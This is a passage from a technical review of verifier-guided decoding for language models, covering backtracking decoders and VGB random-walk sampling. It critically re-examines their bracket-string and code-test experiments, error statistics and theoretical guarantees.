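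The paper reports "standard errors" of 3.06 to 3.29 for these averages, but these figures must be standard deviations. Each prompt scores between 1 and 10, so an average over 100 prompts can't have a standard error that large. The actual standard errors are about 0.3, and the three decoders' averages are too close to tell apart.

The verifier doesn't visibly reduce variety with plain sampling. There is no corresponding figure for the verifier with nucleus sampling, the combination that made the fewest errors. The count used to measure variety also includes incorrect completions, and rewriting part of the prompt would raise it.

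### The errors that remained

Botta and colleagues also examined 225 errors made by the decoder with the verifier, of which 222 were wrong closing brackets. The decoder had spent its quota in all 225 cases, so they suggest that a larger *Q* might help. They add that even a perfect verifier could not have corrected these errors.

The backtracking quota was empty when each error occurred, but that doesn't show it was too small, because a perfect verifier wouldn't have used backtracks on false alarms earlier in the string.

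The paper doesn't give the quota for this run, but it was probably smaller than 4. In the published algorithm, each sampled token can trigger at most one backtrack, because the refill restores at least as many tokens as the decoder erased. A prompt of 31 brackets leaves one bracket and an end marker to sample, so the decoder could backtrack at most twice. One prompt in seven is that long, so the 225 errors probably include some of these prompts. If *Q* was 1 or 2, the results with *Q* = 4 already include the suggested increase.

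The paper lists 23 of the errors individually. In each, the wrong token was the generator's most probable token, so greedy decoding would have chosen it from the same prefix. The probabilities of these tokens ranged from 0.52 to 0.998, with a median of 0.93.

### What caused the improvement?

In one experiment, Botta and colleagues removed the greedy refill, so that the decoder went back to sampling after a backtrack. With nucleus sampling at 0.9, *Q* = 4 and *B* = 4, this version made 245.8 ± 8.7 errors, against 240.0 with no verifier and 179.4 with the full method. At that setting, the verifier had no measurable benefit without greedy refilling.

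This result is surprising because the verifier was 93% accurate on its validation set. With a verifier that caught every error and raised no false alarms, resampling alone should have helped. Nucleus sampling failed on 66.9% of second tries at failed prefixes, so retrying each of the 240 failures once would leave about 161, and three more retries should leave even fewer.

The verifier may reject hard prefixes whether or not the last bracket is right, which would explain the discrepancy. The decoder would then reject right and wrong attempts alike until it used up its backtracking quota, and keep whatever it sampled next. That last attempt would be wrong about as often as the first. The 163 backtracks on 164 failed prefixes look like the same behaviour.

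If so, the full method works mainly by switching to greedy decoding when a prompt is hard. Greedy decoding then writes most of the output on these prompts, since only four brackets remain on average and each refill writes four. The standard error across runs was 1.0 for the full method and 8.7 without greedy refilling, which fits this explanation because greedy decoding makes the same errors every time.

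The obvious comparison is greedy decoding of the same 10,000 prompts with no verifier. The paper doesn't report it, but one can estimate the result from the failed prefixes. Let *w* be the chance that nucleus sampling picks a wrong bracket at a given point. Summed over all such points, *w* gives the 240 errors. Points enter the set of failed prefixes in proportion to *w*, so the failure rates on that set give two more sums:

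$$\sum w^2 \approx 0.669\times 240\approx 161,\qquad \sum_{w>1/2} w \approx 0.666\times 240\approx 160$$

Greedy decoding errs at the points where *w* is above 1/2. Let *G* be the number of these points. Since *w* is never more than 1, *G* is at least 160. For an upper limit, the remaining points have *w* values that add up to 80, and none is above 1/2, so their squares add up to at most 40. That leaves at least 121 for the squares at the *G* points. Between 1/2 and 1, *w*² is at most 1.5*w* − 0.5, so

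$$121 \le 1.5\times 160 - 0.5\,G,\qquad\text{which gives}\quad G\le 238$$

Greedy decoding alone would therefore make roughly 160 to 240 errors, and the full method's 179.4 is within that range. This rough estimate assumes that the new failures resemble the old ones, that each involves one choice between a right and a wrong bracket, and that greedy decoding reaches about the same difficult points. The published results don't rule out that the verifier adds nothing to accuracy, but this estimate doesn't show that it adds nothing.

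The verifier could still be useful if it only recognises hard prompts rather than catching errors. Greedy decoding returns the same completion every time, and such a verifier can confine it to the hard prompts and leave the other completions varied. With plain sampling and the verifier, the decoder produced 5.5 different completions out of ten and made 200 errors, while nucleus sampling gave about the same variety with 240 errors.

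The test without greedy refilling used only nucleus sampling. The result might differ with plain sampling, where about half of the errors are unlikely tokens drawn by chance. A second draw would usually correct such an error, so resampling could help there even with a mediocre verifier.

### Controls for a repeat of the experiment

Most of these questions could be answered cheaply, since the generator is small and a program can check every output.

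- Keep the prompt fixed, and confirm that every output begins with it. Otherwise a balanced string may be the answer to an easier prompt.
- Decode the same 10,000 prompts greedily with no verifier. If this leaves about 180 errors, the verifier's contribution is to variety.
- Replace the learned verifier with one that rejects at random, equally often. Each random rejection would still trigger a greedy refill, so this would measure how much of the gain comes from refilling alone. Botta and colleagues ran this control in their experiment on code, but report no such result for brackets.
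- Replace the learned verifier with the exact one, which they also did only for code, to separate its mistakes from those of the generator and the decoder.
- Remove greedy refilling with plain sampling as well as with nucleus sampling.
- Compare methods that use the same number of generator calls. With *Q* = 4 and *B* = 4, the decoder can add up to 16 calls to an average of four, so a fair rival at the upper limit is best-of-5 with the same verifier. The paper doesn't report the number of calls for brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues later ran block best-of-N and two forms of rejection sampling on a similar bracket task.
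- Test on failed prefixes from prompts that played no part in training the verifier.
- Retrain the generator and the verifier several times, and draw new prompts for each run, so that the standard errors cover more than the randomness of decoding.
- Count variety among correct completions only, at the same settings as the error counts.

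## Decoding when verifier errors accumulate: random backtracking

Botta and colleagues' decoder turns the verifier's score into a yes or no, and the experimenter has to choose a quota and a stride. Rohatgi and colleagues use the score itself. Their verifier is a value function *V*, which estimates the generator's chance of success from each prefix, and their simplest decoder samples the next token with probability proportional to

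$$P(\text{token}\mid\text{prefix})\times V(\text{prefix}+\text{token})$$

With an exact value function, action-level rejection sampling gives every valid string the right probability and takes only one step per token. A learned value function has errors, so each token multiplies the string's probability by another slightly wrong factor. Because the decoder can't go back, these small errors can grow into large output errors as strings get longer. Rohatgi and colleagues call this error amplification.

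### How small errors grow

Their first example uses strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*. The generator picks each letter with probability 1/3, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*, so all valid strings should be equally likely. The value function is exact except for prefixes that end in *a*, where it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

Suppose ε is 0.1. At every step the weights of *a*, *b* and *c* are in the ratio 1.1 : 1 : 0, so the decoder picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is small for a single letter, but it always favors *a*.

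| Length | Average number of *a*s, correct | Average number of *a*s, produced | Probability of all *a*s relative to all *b*s (should be 1) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.6 | 6% |
| 32 | 16 | 16.8 | 21 | 11% |
| 100 | 50 | 52.4 | 13,781 | 19% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 523.8 | about 10^41 | 55% |

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of strings. At length 1,000, for instance, strings with at least 512 *a*s should come up 23% of the time, but the decoder produces them 78% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the distance grows at least in proportion to ε√*H*, where *H* is the length, until it nears its maximum. If strings became 100 times longer, the verifier's error would have to shrink tenfold to keep the distance constant. Any prefix containing *c* has value 0, so every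 output is valid and accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

In their second example, the value function is one token behind, so for every prefix it returns the exact value of the prefix without its last bit. The generator flips a fair coin for each bit, but the goal is for each bit to be 1 with probability 73%. Both candidates for the next bit get the same value, so the decoder also flips a fair coin. At 32 bits, it averages 16 ones instead of 23.4. The value function contains the information needed to choose a bit better only after the decoder has committed to that bit.

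Some inaccurate value functions avoid this problem. The exact value function is consistent, meaning that the value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If an approximate value function is also consistent, it is the exact value function for some slightly different reward, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that its errors don't grow with length. Some methods guarantee consistency by training a second language model and computing values from the ratio of the two models' probabilities. The value functions in the bracket experiments don't have this guarantee, because a separate network estimates the value at each length.

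### Going back at random

VGB, short for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking, adds one option to action-level rejection sampling. At each step, the decoder

1. gives each possible next token a weight, which is the generator's probability for it times the value of the prefix it would produce;
2. gives going back a weight equal to the value of the current prefix;
3. picks one of these moves at random in proportion to the weights, and either appends the token or erases the last one.

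There is no quota or stride to set. The possible prefixes form a tree, with the prompt at the root, one branch for each possible next token, and complete strings at the tips. VGB is a random walk on this tree. At the root it can only go forward, and from a complete string it can only go back. (In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the walk also stays where it is half the time, a standard technical device that makes its long-run behaviour easier to analyse.)

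Backtracking lets the decoder use information that arrives late. In the lagging example, it backtracks 65% of the time after a 0 and 41% of the time after a 1, so 1s are more likely to remain in the output. In the letter example, where the one-way decoder favours *a*, VGB backtracks 51.2% of the time after an *a* and 48.8% of the time after a *b*. This small difference exactly offsets the original bias in the long run.

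The idea comes from theoretical computer science. In 1989 Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum studied how to sample a random solution to a set of constraints using only estimates of how many solutions each partial assignment has. Earlier methods built the solution one piece at a time and amplified the errors in these estimates. The Sinclair–Jerrum walk avoids this by moving both up and down the tree of partial assignments. This walk is the special case of VGB in which the generator picks every token with equal probability and the reward is 0 or 1, because a prefix's value is then the share of its completions that are valid.

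### Why errors at unfinished prefixes cancel

As a small example, suppose there is one bracket type, the prompt is `(`, the full length is 4, and the generator picks `(` or `)` with equal probability. The two valid strings, `(())` and `()()`, should each come up half the time. Suppose also that the value function returns twice the true value for `((` and is otherwise exact.

Each connection in the tree joins a prefix to a version one token longer. Its weight is the generator's probability of producing the longer version from the prompt, times that version's estimated value. The VGB rule is equivalent to choosing among the connections at the current prefix with probability proportional to their weights.

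| Connection | True value of the longer string | Estimated value | Weight, in eighths |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` to `((` | 1/4 | 1/2 | 2 |
| `((` to `(()` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `(()` to `(())` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `(` to `()` | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| `()` to `()(` | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| `()(` to `()()` | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Action-level rejection sampling chooses `((` over `()` by 2 to 1, so it returns `(())` two thirds of the time. VGB also enters `((` too often, but it then backtracks to `(` two thirds of the time, compared with half the time from `()`. The inflated value of `((` makes VGB more likely both to enter that prefix and to backtrack from it.

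In the long run, a walk of this kind spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete string has only one connection, whose weight is the generator's probability for the string times the result of the final check. Both valid strings have a weight of 1, so VGB visits them equally often. As long as the final check is exact, errors in the estimates for unfinished prefixes such as `((` affect how long the walk takes, but not the proportions in which it eventually visits the complete strings.

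The argument applies to the walk's long-run behavior, but in the experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues save time by stopping the walk at the first complete string it reaches. In the small tree, this returns `(())` with probability 6/11, or about 55%, which is closer than 67% to the correct 50%. The inflated estimate affects one of the three connections on the way to `(())`, and stopping early averages the error over the three instead of cancelling it. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge that stopping early can bias the output and leave the size of the bias as an open question.

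### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 4.1 assumes that the final check is exact and that, for every unfinished prefix, the estimated value is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. It runs the walk for a fixed number of steps, on the order of

$$H^2(1+\varepsilon)^4\log(1/\delta)$$

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. The walk then ends at a complete string with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)*H*). When it does, the distribution of that string is within δ of the correct one in total variation distance. Otherwise the decoder starts again, so one complete string takes on the order of *H*³ steps, or *H*² with a modification that makes the walk stay longer at complete strings.

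For long strings this is far better than whole-string rejection, whose running time can grow exponentially with length. But the theorem doesn't give a practical estimate of running time. The number of steps in the proof is over 9,000 for a string of 17 tokens, even if the value function is exact. The assumption also requires the estimate to be exactly 0 when the true value is 0, as it is for any prefix that can't be completed. The networks in the bracket experiments don't strictly meet this requirement, because they end in a sigmoid function, whose output is always above 0.

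Theorem 4.2 relaxes both assumptions. The final check may be inexact, and the errors only have to be small on average. At each length, the average ratio of estimated to true value must be at most 1 + ε, and so must the average of the inverse ratio. The number of steps rises to the order of *H*⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, and the guarantee is weaker. Leaving aside a set of strings with total probability at most δ under the correct distribution, VGB produces each string with at least

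$$\frac{\delta}{48\,H\,(1+\varepsilon)^2}$$

times its correct probability. For 32 tokens, with ε and δ both 0.1, that factor is about 1 in 18,600. A string that should come up 1% of the time might therefore come up once in 1.9 million runs, each of which could take hundreds of billions of steps. The point of the theorem is that the loss grows only in proportion to length, while for action-level rejection sampling it can grow exponentially. It doesn't promise correct proportions, or even that most outputs will be complete. Someone who can check finished strings could still draw many of them and keep a valid one.

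The averages in Theorem 4.2 are over the correct distribution, meaning valid strings in the right proportions. Training doesn't directly control these averages, because the training strings come from the generator. For example, in the coin-flip task with the secret second half, from the section on training the verifier, the ratio of true to estimated value never exceeds 1 + 1/65,536 when averaged over the generator's strings. Backtracking still doesn't help find the secret, because the value function doesn't contain it.

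Training also uses squared error, which penalises differences between estimated and true values, but both theorems need accurate ratios. An estimate that is 0.02 too high hardly matters when the true value is 0.9, but it is three times the true value when that value is 0.01. In an extreme case, the generator flips a fair coin for each of 32 bits, only one string is valid, and the value function is exact except that it returns 0 for every prefix of up to 16 bits. Its error never exceeds 1/65,536, yet it gives no guidance for the first half of the string. Rohatgi and colleagues offer a partial remedy for cases where no estimate is off by more than ε times the prompt's overall success rate. Adding that amount to every estimate then satisfies the condition of Theorem 4.2, with 2ε in place of ε. For a prompt that the generator completes correctly 2.8% of the time, an ε of 0.5 allows errors of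 up to 1.4 percentage points.

### The two examples with trained value functions

The value functions in the letter and lagging examples are built by hand, so Rohatgi and colleagues also tested trained ones. In both tests the decoders used the true reward for the last token, which rules out invalid outputs.

The ABC task is the letter example with small networks trained on 500, 1,000 or 10,000 samples. At lengths from 5 to 10, VGB matched the correct distribution more closely than action-level rejection sampling did, and its advantage grew with length. The number of steps grew roughly with the square of the length when training data was plentiful, and possibly faster when it was scarce.

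The parity task produces a lag naturally. The generator writes blocks of four or five bits. It picks all but the last bit of a block by coin flips, then sets the last bit to 1 if the block has an odd number of 1s so far, and to 0 otherwise. A string is valid if every block ends in 0. The last coin flip in a block therefore determines whether the block ends in 0, but to predict this at that point the network has to learn whether a count is odd or even, which is known to be hard to learn with the usual training methods. One token later, the network only needs to check the last bit.

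With ten blocks, a one-way decoder that has no guidance at the decisive flips gets them all right about once in 1,024 runs. VGB can backtrack and redo a flip. Except at the earliest stages of training, it found valid strings in less actual computing time than action-level rejection sampling, and the gap widened with length.

### Accuracy and variety on one bracket prompt

For the first Dyck experiment, Rohatgi and colleagues used the prompt of 16 round brackets described earlier, which the generator completes correctly 2.8% of the time. Each completion has 16 brackets and an end marker, for a total of 17 tokens. No decoder had access to the true reward, so all could return invalid strings. The table shows selected results for 3,000 completions per decoder, with a value function trained for 40 epochs (passes over the training data).

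| Decoder | Average steps | Valid | Different valid strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| Action-level rejection sampling | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |
| Block best-of-4, one-token blocks | 68 | 86.8% | 79 |
| Block best-of-8, one-token blocks | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| Block best-of-32, eight-token blocks | 544 | 89.9% | 70 |
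| Block rejection sampling, 32 candidates, eight-token blocks | 544 | 69.3% | 132 |

Block rejection sampling picks a candidate block at random, with probability proportional to its value, while block best-of-N always picks the block with the highest value. No block method beat VGB on both accuracy and diversity. Some versions of block best-of-N were more accurate than VGB but kept returning the same few strings. One version of block rejection sampling found 140 different valid strings, slightly more than VGB, but only 64.5% of its output was valid.

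The counts in the variety column depend partly on accuracy, because a decoder that produces more valid strings has more chances to find different ones. The generator's 43 came from about 84 valid strings, while VGB's 137 came from about 2,800 and action-level rejection sampling's 132 from about 1,740. The counts therefore show only that VGB's higher accuracy didn't reduce its variety, not that VGB is more varied than action-level rejection sampling.

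VGB also took 23 times as many steps as action-level rejection sampling. In the same number of steps, one could run action-level rejection sampling 23 times and use the value function to choose among the results, but the paper doesn't report this comparison. If an exact check were available, repeating action-level rejection sampling until it succeeded would take about 29 steps per valid string, compared with about 422 for VGB. The only reason to prefer VGB would then be its distribution over valid strings.

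Another result supports backtracking before the string is complete. On a prompt where action-level rejection sampling succeeded about half the time, the first fatal error usually came at token 4, 5, 6 or 8 of 17. The average estimated value dropped soon afterwards, so the value function could detect the error well before the end.

### Proportions on twelve prompts

The second experiment tested those proportions on the 12 hard prompts that the generator completes correctly 1% to 10% of the time. This time the decoders used the true reward for the last token, and action-level rejection sampling started over whenever it got stuck, so every output was valid. For each decoder, Rohatgi and colleagues compared the positions of the opening brackets in 1,000 completions with those in 10,000 correct samples from whole-string rejection.

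From the fifth epoch of verifier training on, VGB had a lower average error than action-level rejection sampling. After 40 epochs, its error was lower on all 12 prompts, averaging 0.25 against 0.39. The largest reduction was from 0.54 to 0.18, and the smallest was from 0.32 to 0.30. The error measure is only a proxy because it ignores bracket types and how the positions combine within a string.

Whole-string rejection gets the proportions exactly right and needs no value function. It averaged 604 steps per valid string on these 12 prompts, while VGB averaged 416 and used fewer steps on 10 of them. But training each value function took 10,000 completions of 17 tokens, or 170,000 generator calls. Since VGB used 188 fewer steps per string on average, it would have to produce about 900 valid strings from a prompt to offset the training calls.

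Even with an exact value function, VGB takes *H*² steps on average to reach a complete string of *H* tokens, or 289 steps for 17 tokens. This is because the weights of the next tokens add up to the value of the current prefix, so the walk is equally likely to go forward or back. Whole-string rejection takes *H*/*q* steps when the generator succeeds with probability *q*, so it takes fewer steps than VGB with exact values whenever *q* is above 1/*H*, or about 6% here. VGB's advantage should be much larger on long outputs that the generator almost never gets right, but these experiments don't include any.

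Momentum shortens the walk by making it less likely to change direction. On the single prompt, it cut the average from 393 steps to 78 with no loss of accuracy. But on the 12 prompts, its proportions were no better than those of action-level rejection sampling. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that there may be a fundamental trade-off between speed and correct proportions. Stopping early is probably part of the explanation. Momentum doesn't change the long-run proportions, but a walk that rarely turns around before its first complete string behaves much like a one-way decoder.

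### Follow-ups from 2026

Jeon and Tao (2026), in *Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets*, extend VGB to generators of images and robot trajectories. These generators start from random noise and remove it in stages, so they backtrack by adding some noise. The weights at intermediate stages follow a different formula from VGB's. As in VGB, though, the weight at the last stage depends only on the exact final reward, and the long-run proportions are correct however inaccurate the verifier is. With a form of momentum, the expected number of moves before the first finished sample grows only in proportion to the number of stages. However, the correct proportions require the steps that add noise to match the steps that remove it, and a mismatch can bias the output even if the verifier is perfect.

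This version depends just as much on an exact final reward, which many applications don't have. If the final score is also learned, the walk converges to whatever that score favours. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a case in which a misleading verifier steered guided sampling towards a wrong answer, so that it performed worse than the generator alone.

VGB may backtrack more than necessary when only one valid string is needed. In *Caterpillar of Thoughts*, Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari (2026) study how to reach a target in the fewest steps when a decoder may resume from any earlier prefix, which includes VGB as a special case. They prove that the best strategy never has to undo more than the latest step. This strategy keeps one prefix, extends it, and accepts the extension only if that lowers the expected number of remaining steps. On brackets, it resembles tokenwise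 rejection sampling, except that it also rejects prefixes that can be completed but would take the generator many draws to continue.

The strategy depends on knowing the expected number of remaining steps. Azarmehr and colleagues show that an efficient method still exists if the decoder can repeat its estimates and their errors are random and independent. If an adversary can choose errors within a factor of 1 ± ε, no efficient method exists in their setting. One good token might reduce the expected number of remaining steps from 1,000 to 998, and a 1% error can easily hide that improvement. Theorem 4.1 tolerates errors within a factor of 1 ± ε, but in estimates of a different quantity, the generator's chance of success.

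## From brackets to practical models: what carries over

Botta et al. and Rohatgi et al. also tried their decoders on pretrained language models, in both cases to write tests for a short Python function. As with brackets, a program can check every answer. But the generator has learned from a huge collection of real text and code, so nobody knows exactly which prompts are unfamiliar to it.

### Writing tests with CodeLlama

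The first paper used CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023, without changing its weights. Each prompt contains eight tests of a function that adds two numbers, as a format example, followed by a function that appends an item to a list and has a made-up name such as `ovs`. The model has to write eight tests for this second function. One correct test is `assert ovs([1, 2], 3) == [1, 2, 3]`. CodeLlama also wrote `assert ovs([2], 1) == [1, 2]`, which puts the new item at the wrong end. In another completion, it wrote only seven tests before moving on to a different function.

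A run has 100 completions, ten for each of ten function names, and should produce 800 tests. The score is the number of distinct correct tests divided by 800. Repeated tests seem to count only once per run, because greedy decoding, which produces much the same tests every time, scores 0.013, or about ten distinct correct tests. A decoder can raise its score by making fewer errors or producing fewer repeats, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

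The verifier was again a single linear layer on the generator's activations, and the decoder again had a quota of 4 and a stride of 4. The table gives averages over five runs with standard errors. All the decoders in the table used nucleus sampling at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the best of the 42 combinations the researchers tried without a verifier.

| Decoder | Score | Generator calls |
|---|---|---|
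| Backtracking, exact verifier | 0.719 ± 0.022 | – |
| Backtracking, trained verifier | 0.714 ± 0.011 | 39,443 ± 235 |
| Block best-of-2 | 0.684 ± 0.038 | 39,364 ± 1,252 |
| Backtracking, random verifier | 0.663 ± 0.027 | – |
| No verifier | 0.660 ± 0.042 | 38,231 ± 165 |
| Block best-of-4 | 0.623 ± 0.036 | 65,496 ± 7,638 |
| Block best-of-8 | 0.559 ± 0.038 | 122,933 ± 3,832 |

The trained verifier's lead over no verifier is 0.054 with a standard error of 0.043, so it could easily be chance. Its lead is 1.7 standard errors over the random verifier and less than one over block best-of-2. Only the gaps to block best-of-4 and block best-of-8 are larger than two standard errors (2.4 and 3.9).

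These standard errors may be standard deviations, as in the paper's table on the variety of bracket completions. If the 100 completions in a run are independent, the average of five runs should have a standard error of about 0.03 at most, but the paper reports values as high as 0.07. If these values are standard deviations, the trained verifier would be 2.8 standard errors ahead of no verifier and 3.9 ahead of the random one, which is fairly strong evidence, but still only 1.7 ahead of block best-of-2.

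The verifier helps more when the sampling is worse, as it did on brackets. At a temperature of 1.2 with no nucleus cut-off, it raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440, a clear difference on either reading. But nucleus sampling without the verifier scores 0.660, so there is little reason to use that setting.

Backtracking compares better on computation than the table suggests. The trained verifier added about 1,200 calls, or 3%, which is roughly three of the four allowed backtracks per completion. Block best-of-2 appears to need as few calls as backtracking only because its program stopped after the eighth test, while the other decoders kept generating irrelevant text up to the 384-token limit. Judging from the best-of-N counts, one set of eight tests for every prompt takes 15,000 to 20,000 calls. If every decoder had stopped after the eighth test, backtracking would have needed about half as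 many calls as block best-of-2 for a score at least as good.

### How much the design of the verifier mattered

Botta and colleagues trained verifiers on 14 of CodeLlama's layers and chose layer 27, which gave the 0.714 in the table. The last layer scored 0.688, and they suspect that its activations are too specialised in predicting the next token. But the 14 scores, which average 0.694, vary less than would be expected from their standard errors, so there is little reason to prefer any layer. The average is also a fairer estimate of a verifier's benefit than the best of the 14 scores, and it is only 0.031 above the random verifier's score.

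With layer 27, the decoder scored higher with a rejection threshold of 0.1 (0.714) than with 0.5 (0.676), but with the last layer it scored higher with 0.5 (0.688) than with 0.1 (0.677). Deeper verifiers made no visible difference. Networks of two, four and eight layers reached 97% validation accuracy instead of 96%, and the decoder scored between 0.684 and 0.699 with them. The paper also reports a drop to 0.622 with a stride of 10, but its full results list that figure under plain sampling, where the score with a stride of 4 was 0.639.

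It makes sense that these choices hardly mattered, because even the exact verifier scored only 0.719, and raising its quota to 10 didn't help. The researchers conclude that CodeLlama itself was the bottleneck. Repeated tests and lists that are too short may also explain part of the shortfall, and a check for incorrect tests might not catch them.

On code, a random verifier scored about the same as no verifier, even though it also triggers greedy refills. The bracket experiment lacked this control. Removing the greedy refill from the full method lowered the code score only from 0.714 to 0.711, but on brackets it eliminated the whole improvement. So if the verifier helps on code, it does so by choosing good places to backtrack, whereas on brackets the switch to greedy decoding could explain all of the gain.

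### Misleading function names

The researchers made prompts unfamiliar by giving the append function a misleading name, such as `add` or `exp`. This lowered the score from 0.660 to 0.606 ± 0.034 without a verifier, but only from 0.714 to 0.710 ± 0.029 with the trained verifier. The gap of 0.104 between the two scores with misleading names is 2.3 standard errors, and is the best evidence in the paper that a learned verifier helps a pretrained model on unusual prompts.

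The verifier's training data didn't include these names, so the prompts were new to the verifier as well, unlike those in the bracket experiment. The change was mild, though, because the function's code was still in the prompt and the correct answers were the same as before. A verifier that had learned what a correct append test looks like could ignore the name. The verifier's lead was 0.050 larger with misleading names than with ordinary ones, but the standard error was 0.062, so the data don't establish that it helps more with misleading names.

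### Random backtracking with Qwen

Rohatgi and colleagues gave a similar task to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They asked for one test instead of eight and fixed the length of the answer at 32 tokens. They trained a single value function on completions of 50,000 prompts and used it on new prompts of the same kind, whereas in the bracket task each prompt had its own value function.

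The decoders used the true reward for the last token, so every test they returned was valid, and the comparison was about whether they produced different kinds of tests in the right proportions. The researchers measured how far the list lengths in 1,000 tests departed from those in a correctly distributed sample. The error was 69.8 ± 8.0 for VGB and 92.2 ± 6.6 for action-level rejection sampling. This is a 24% reduction, and the difference is about two standard errors. The two decoders did about equally well on the types of items in the lists and on the share of distinct tests (37.4% and 37.0%). VGB's advantage carried over from brackets but was smaller than the average reduction of 36% there.

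VGB's advantage over action-level rejection sampling also depended on the input to the value function, the average of the generator's activations over all the tokens written so far. When the researchers used only the activations at the last token, VGB was no longer more accurate. They suspect that those activations mostly reflect recent tokens. The linear verifier in the first paper also uses only the last token's activations, which may be enough for brackets but not for errors that depend on much earlier text.

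Their other test on Qwen used a simple formula as the value function instead of a trained verifier. The prompt asked for a one-sentence story without the letter "e", again 32 tokens long. Only 6 of 10,000 ordinary samples succeeded, so whole-string rejection would take about 53,000 generator calls per success. Under the formula, an unfinished story with *n* tokens to go has value α^*n* if it contains no "e" so far, and 0 if it does. The researchers tried α from 0.1 to 0.5. Over that range, VGB backtracks between 11% and 38% of the time at a point where 80% of the next-token probability avoids the letter.

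With this value function, action-level rejection sampling is the same as masking, which forbids every token that contains an "e". Masking produced a story about someone who wants to buy two "hamburgars". The model had started a word that it couldn't finish correctly, and the mask forced a misspelling. VGB can go back and choose another word. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini judged VGB's stories more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probability. The difference in probability grew as story length increased from 8 to 32 tokens. Masking can also get stuck when almost every likely next token contains an "e", and in one extreme case it took 148,251 steps to finish a single 16-token story.

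### Where a parser is enough

Masking is already used in practice to enforce syntax. In grammar-constrained decoding, a parser tracks the text as the model generates it and rules out any token that would break the grammar. Özgü and colleagues name Syncode, XGrammar and Outlines as tools that do this. The parser also has to track unfinished words, because a model's tokens rarely line up with the grammar's symbols. After `bv`, for instance, it must allow for both the `bvand` and `bvor` commands.

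Pure syntax, then, doesn't require a learned verifier. The grammar of brackets, a data format or a programming language is already written down, and a parser applies it without the false alarms and missed errors of a trained classifier. Masking can distort the proportions of valid outputs, but fixing that requires better probabilities rather than an error detector.

Grammars don't cover everything that a program can check. A database query may be grammatical but refer to a column that doesn't exist. *ITERGEN* (Ugare, Gumaste and colleagues, 2025) handles such cases with hand-written rules and backtracking. The model writes until it completes a table or column name, and a program looks the name up in the database's list. If the name isn't there, the decoder erases it and tries again. On average, this improved results by 18.5% over grammar-constrained decoding alone.

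Their decoder differs from the one in the bracket experiments in two useful ways. It erases a meaningful unit, such as a name, instead of a fixed number of tokens. It also slightly lowers the probability of tokens it has already erased, so it is less likely than a greedy refill to repeat an error. Backtracking evidently has practical value, but these results used an exact check rather than a learned one.

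### Five properties of the bracket task

A learned verifier is worth using only where nobody can write an adequate rule. Whether the bracket results apply in such cases depends on how many of the bracket task's convenient features those cases share. The first four features are part of the task itself.

| Property | Code syntax | Formal proofs | Open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact labels | yes | yes, for the formal statement | no |
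| A definite first error | yes | partly | rarely |
| Short outputs | sometimes | rarely | rarely |
| One dominant type of error | no, but the types are known | no | no |

**Exact labels.** Parsers and proof checkers provide labels as reliable as those for brackets. Most other checks are less reliable than they seem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. Even in Lean, a widely used system for formal proofs, the checker confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Human labels are worse, with errors in about 20% of those in PRM800K, a well-known set of judgments on individual steps of maths solutions. The bracket verifier learned from 792 strings with no labelling errors, so we can infer little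 from its success about learning from labels with errors.

Programs and formal proofs, like bracket sequences, can have a definite first error. A parser can find the first token that makes a valid program impossible, and a proof assistant stops at the first step it can't accept. But a proof attempt can also consist entirely of legal steps and never reach its goal, so the verifier also needs a value function to estimate how likely the generator is to finish. In ordinary reasoning, a model can recover from its first error, for example by noticing a slip in its arithmetic and correcting it three lines later. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) avoids having to locate the first error by labeling every token with the outcome of the whole solution, which is correct, incorrect or unfinished at the length limit. Open-ended answers may have no first error to find,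 because an essay can be bad without containing any sentence that is wrong.

**Short outputs.** The bracket decoders wrote between one and 16 brackets, while a proof or a long answer can run to thousands of tokens. A verifier that raises a false alarm on 1% of good tokens would hardly matter over four brackets, but over the 384 tokens of the CodeLlama task it would raise almost four false alarms, enough to use up the whole quota. VGB, which backtracks at random, needs about 147,000 steps to write 384 tokens one at a time, even with an exact value function. Working with blocks of tokens would cut the number of steps drastically, but each step would require the generator to write several whole blocks.

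Nearly all the bracket errors left after decoding were wrong closing brackets, while CodeLlama's errors were more varied. Razin and colleagues showed that a linear verifier can recognise a new error only if the generator represents it much like the errors in the training data, so a wider range of errors requires more examples. A program can produce examples of every type of syntax error because each one breaks a known rule, but proofs and arguments can fail in ways that nobody has listed.

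The last property is the verifier's access to the generator's activations, which depends less on the task than on who runs the model. Companies can read the activations of their own models, and anyone can read those of a model whose weights are public. Customers who reach a model only through a provider's interface usually can't, so they would need a separate verifier, which requires extra computation.

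### Learned verifiers on harder problems

Maths problems in ordinary language lack most of these properties, and learned verifiers have a mixed record on them. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. They compared verifier-guided beam search with independent sampling of the same number of finished solutions. At each step of the beam search, the generator proposed eight continuations for every partial solution the decoder had kept, the verifier scored them all, and the decoder kept the best. The researchers measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one generated solution was correct.

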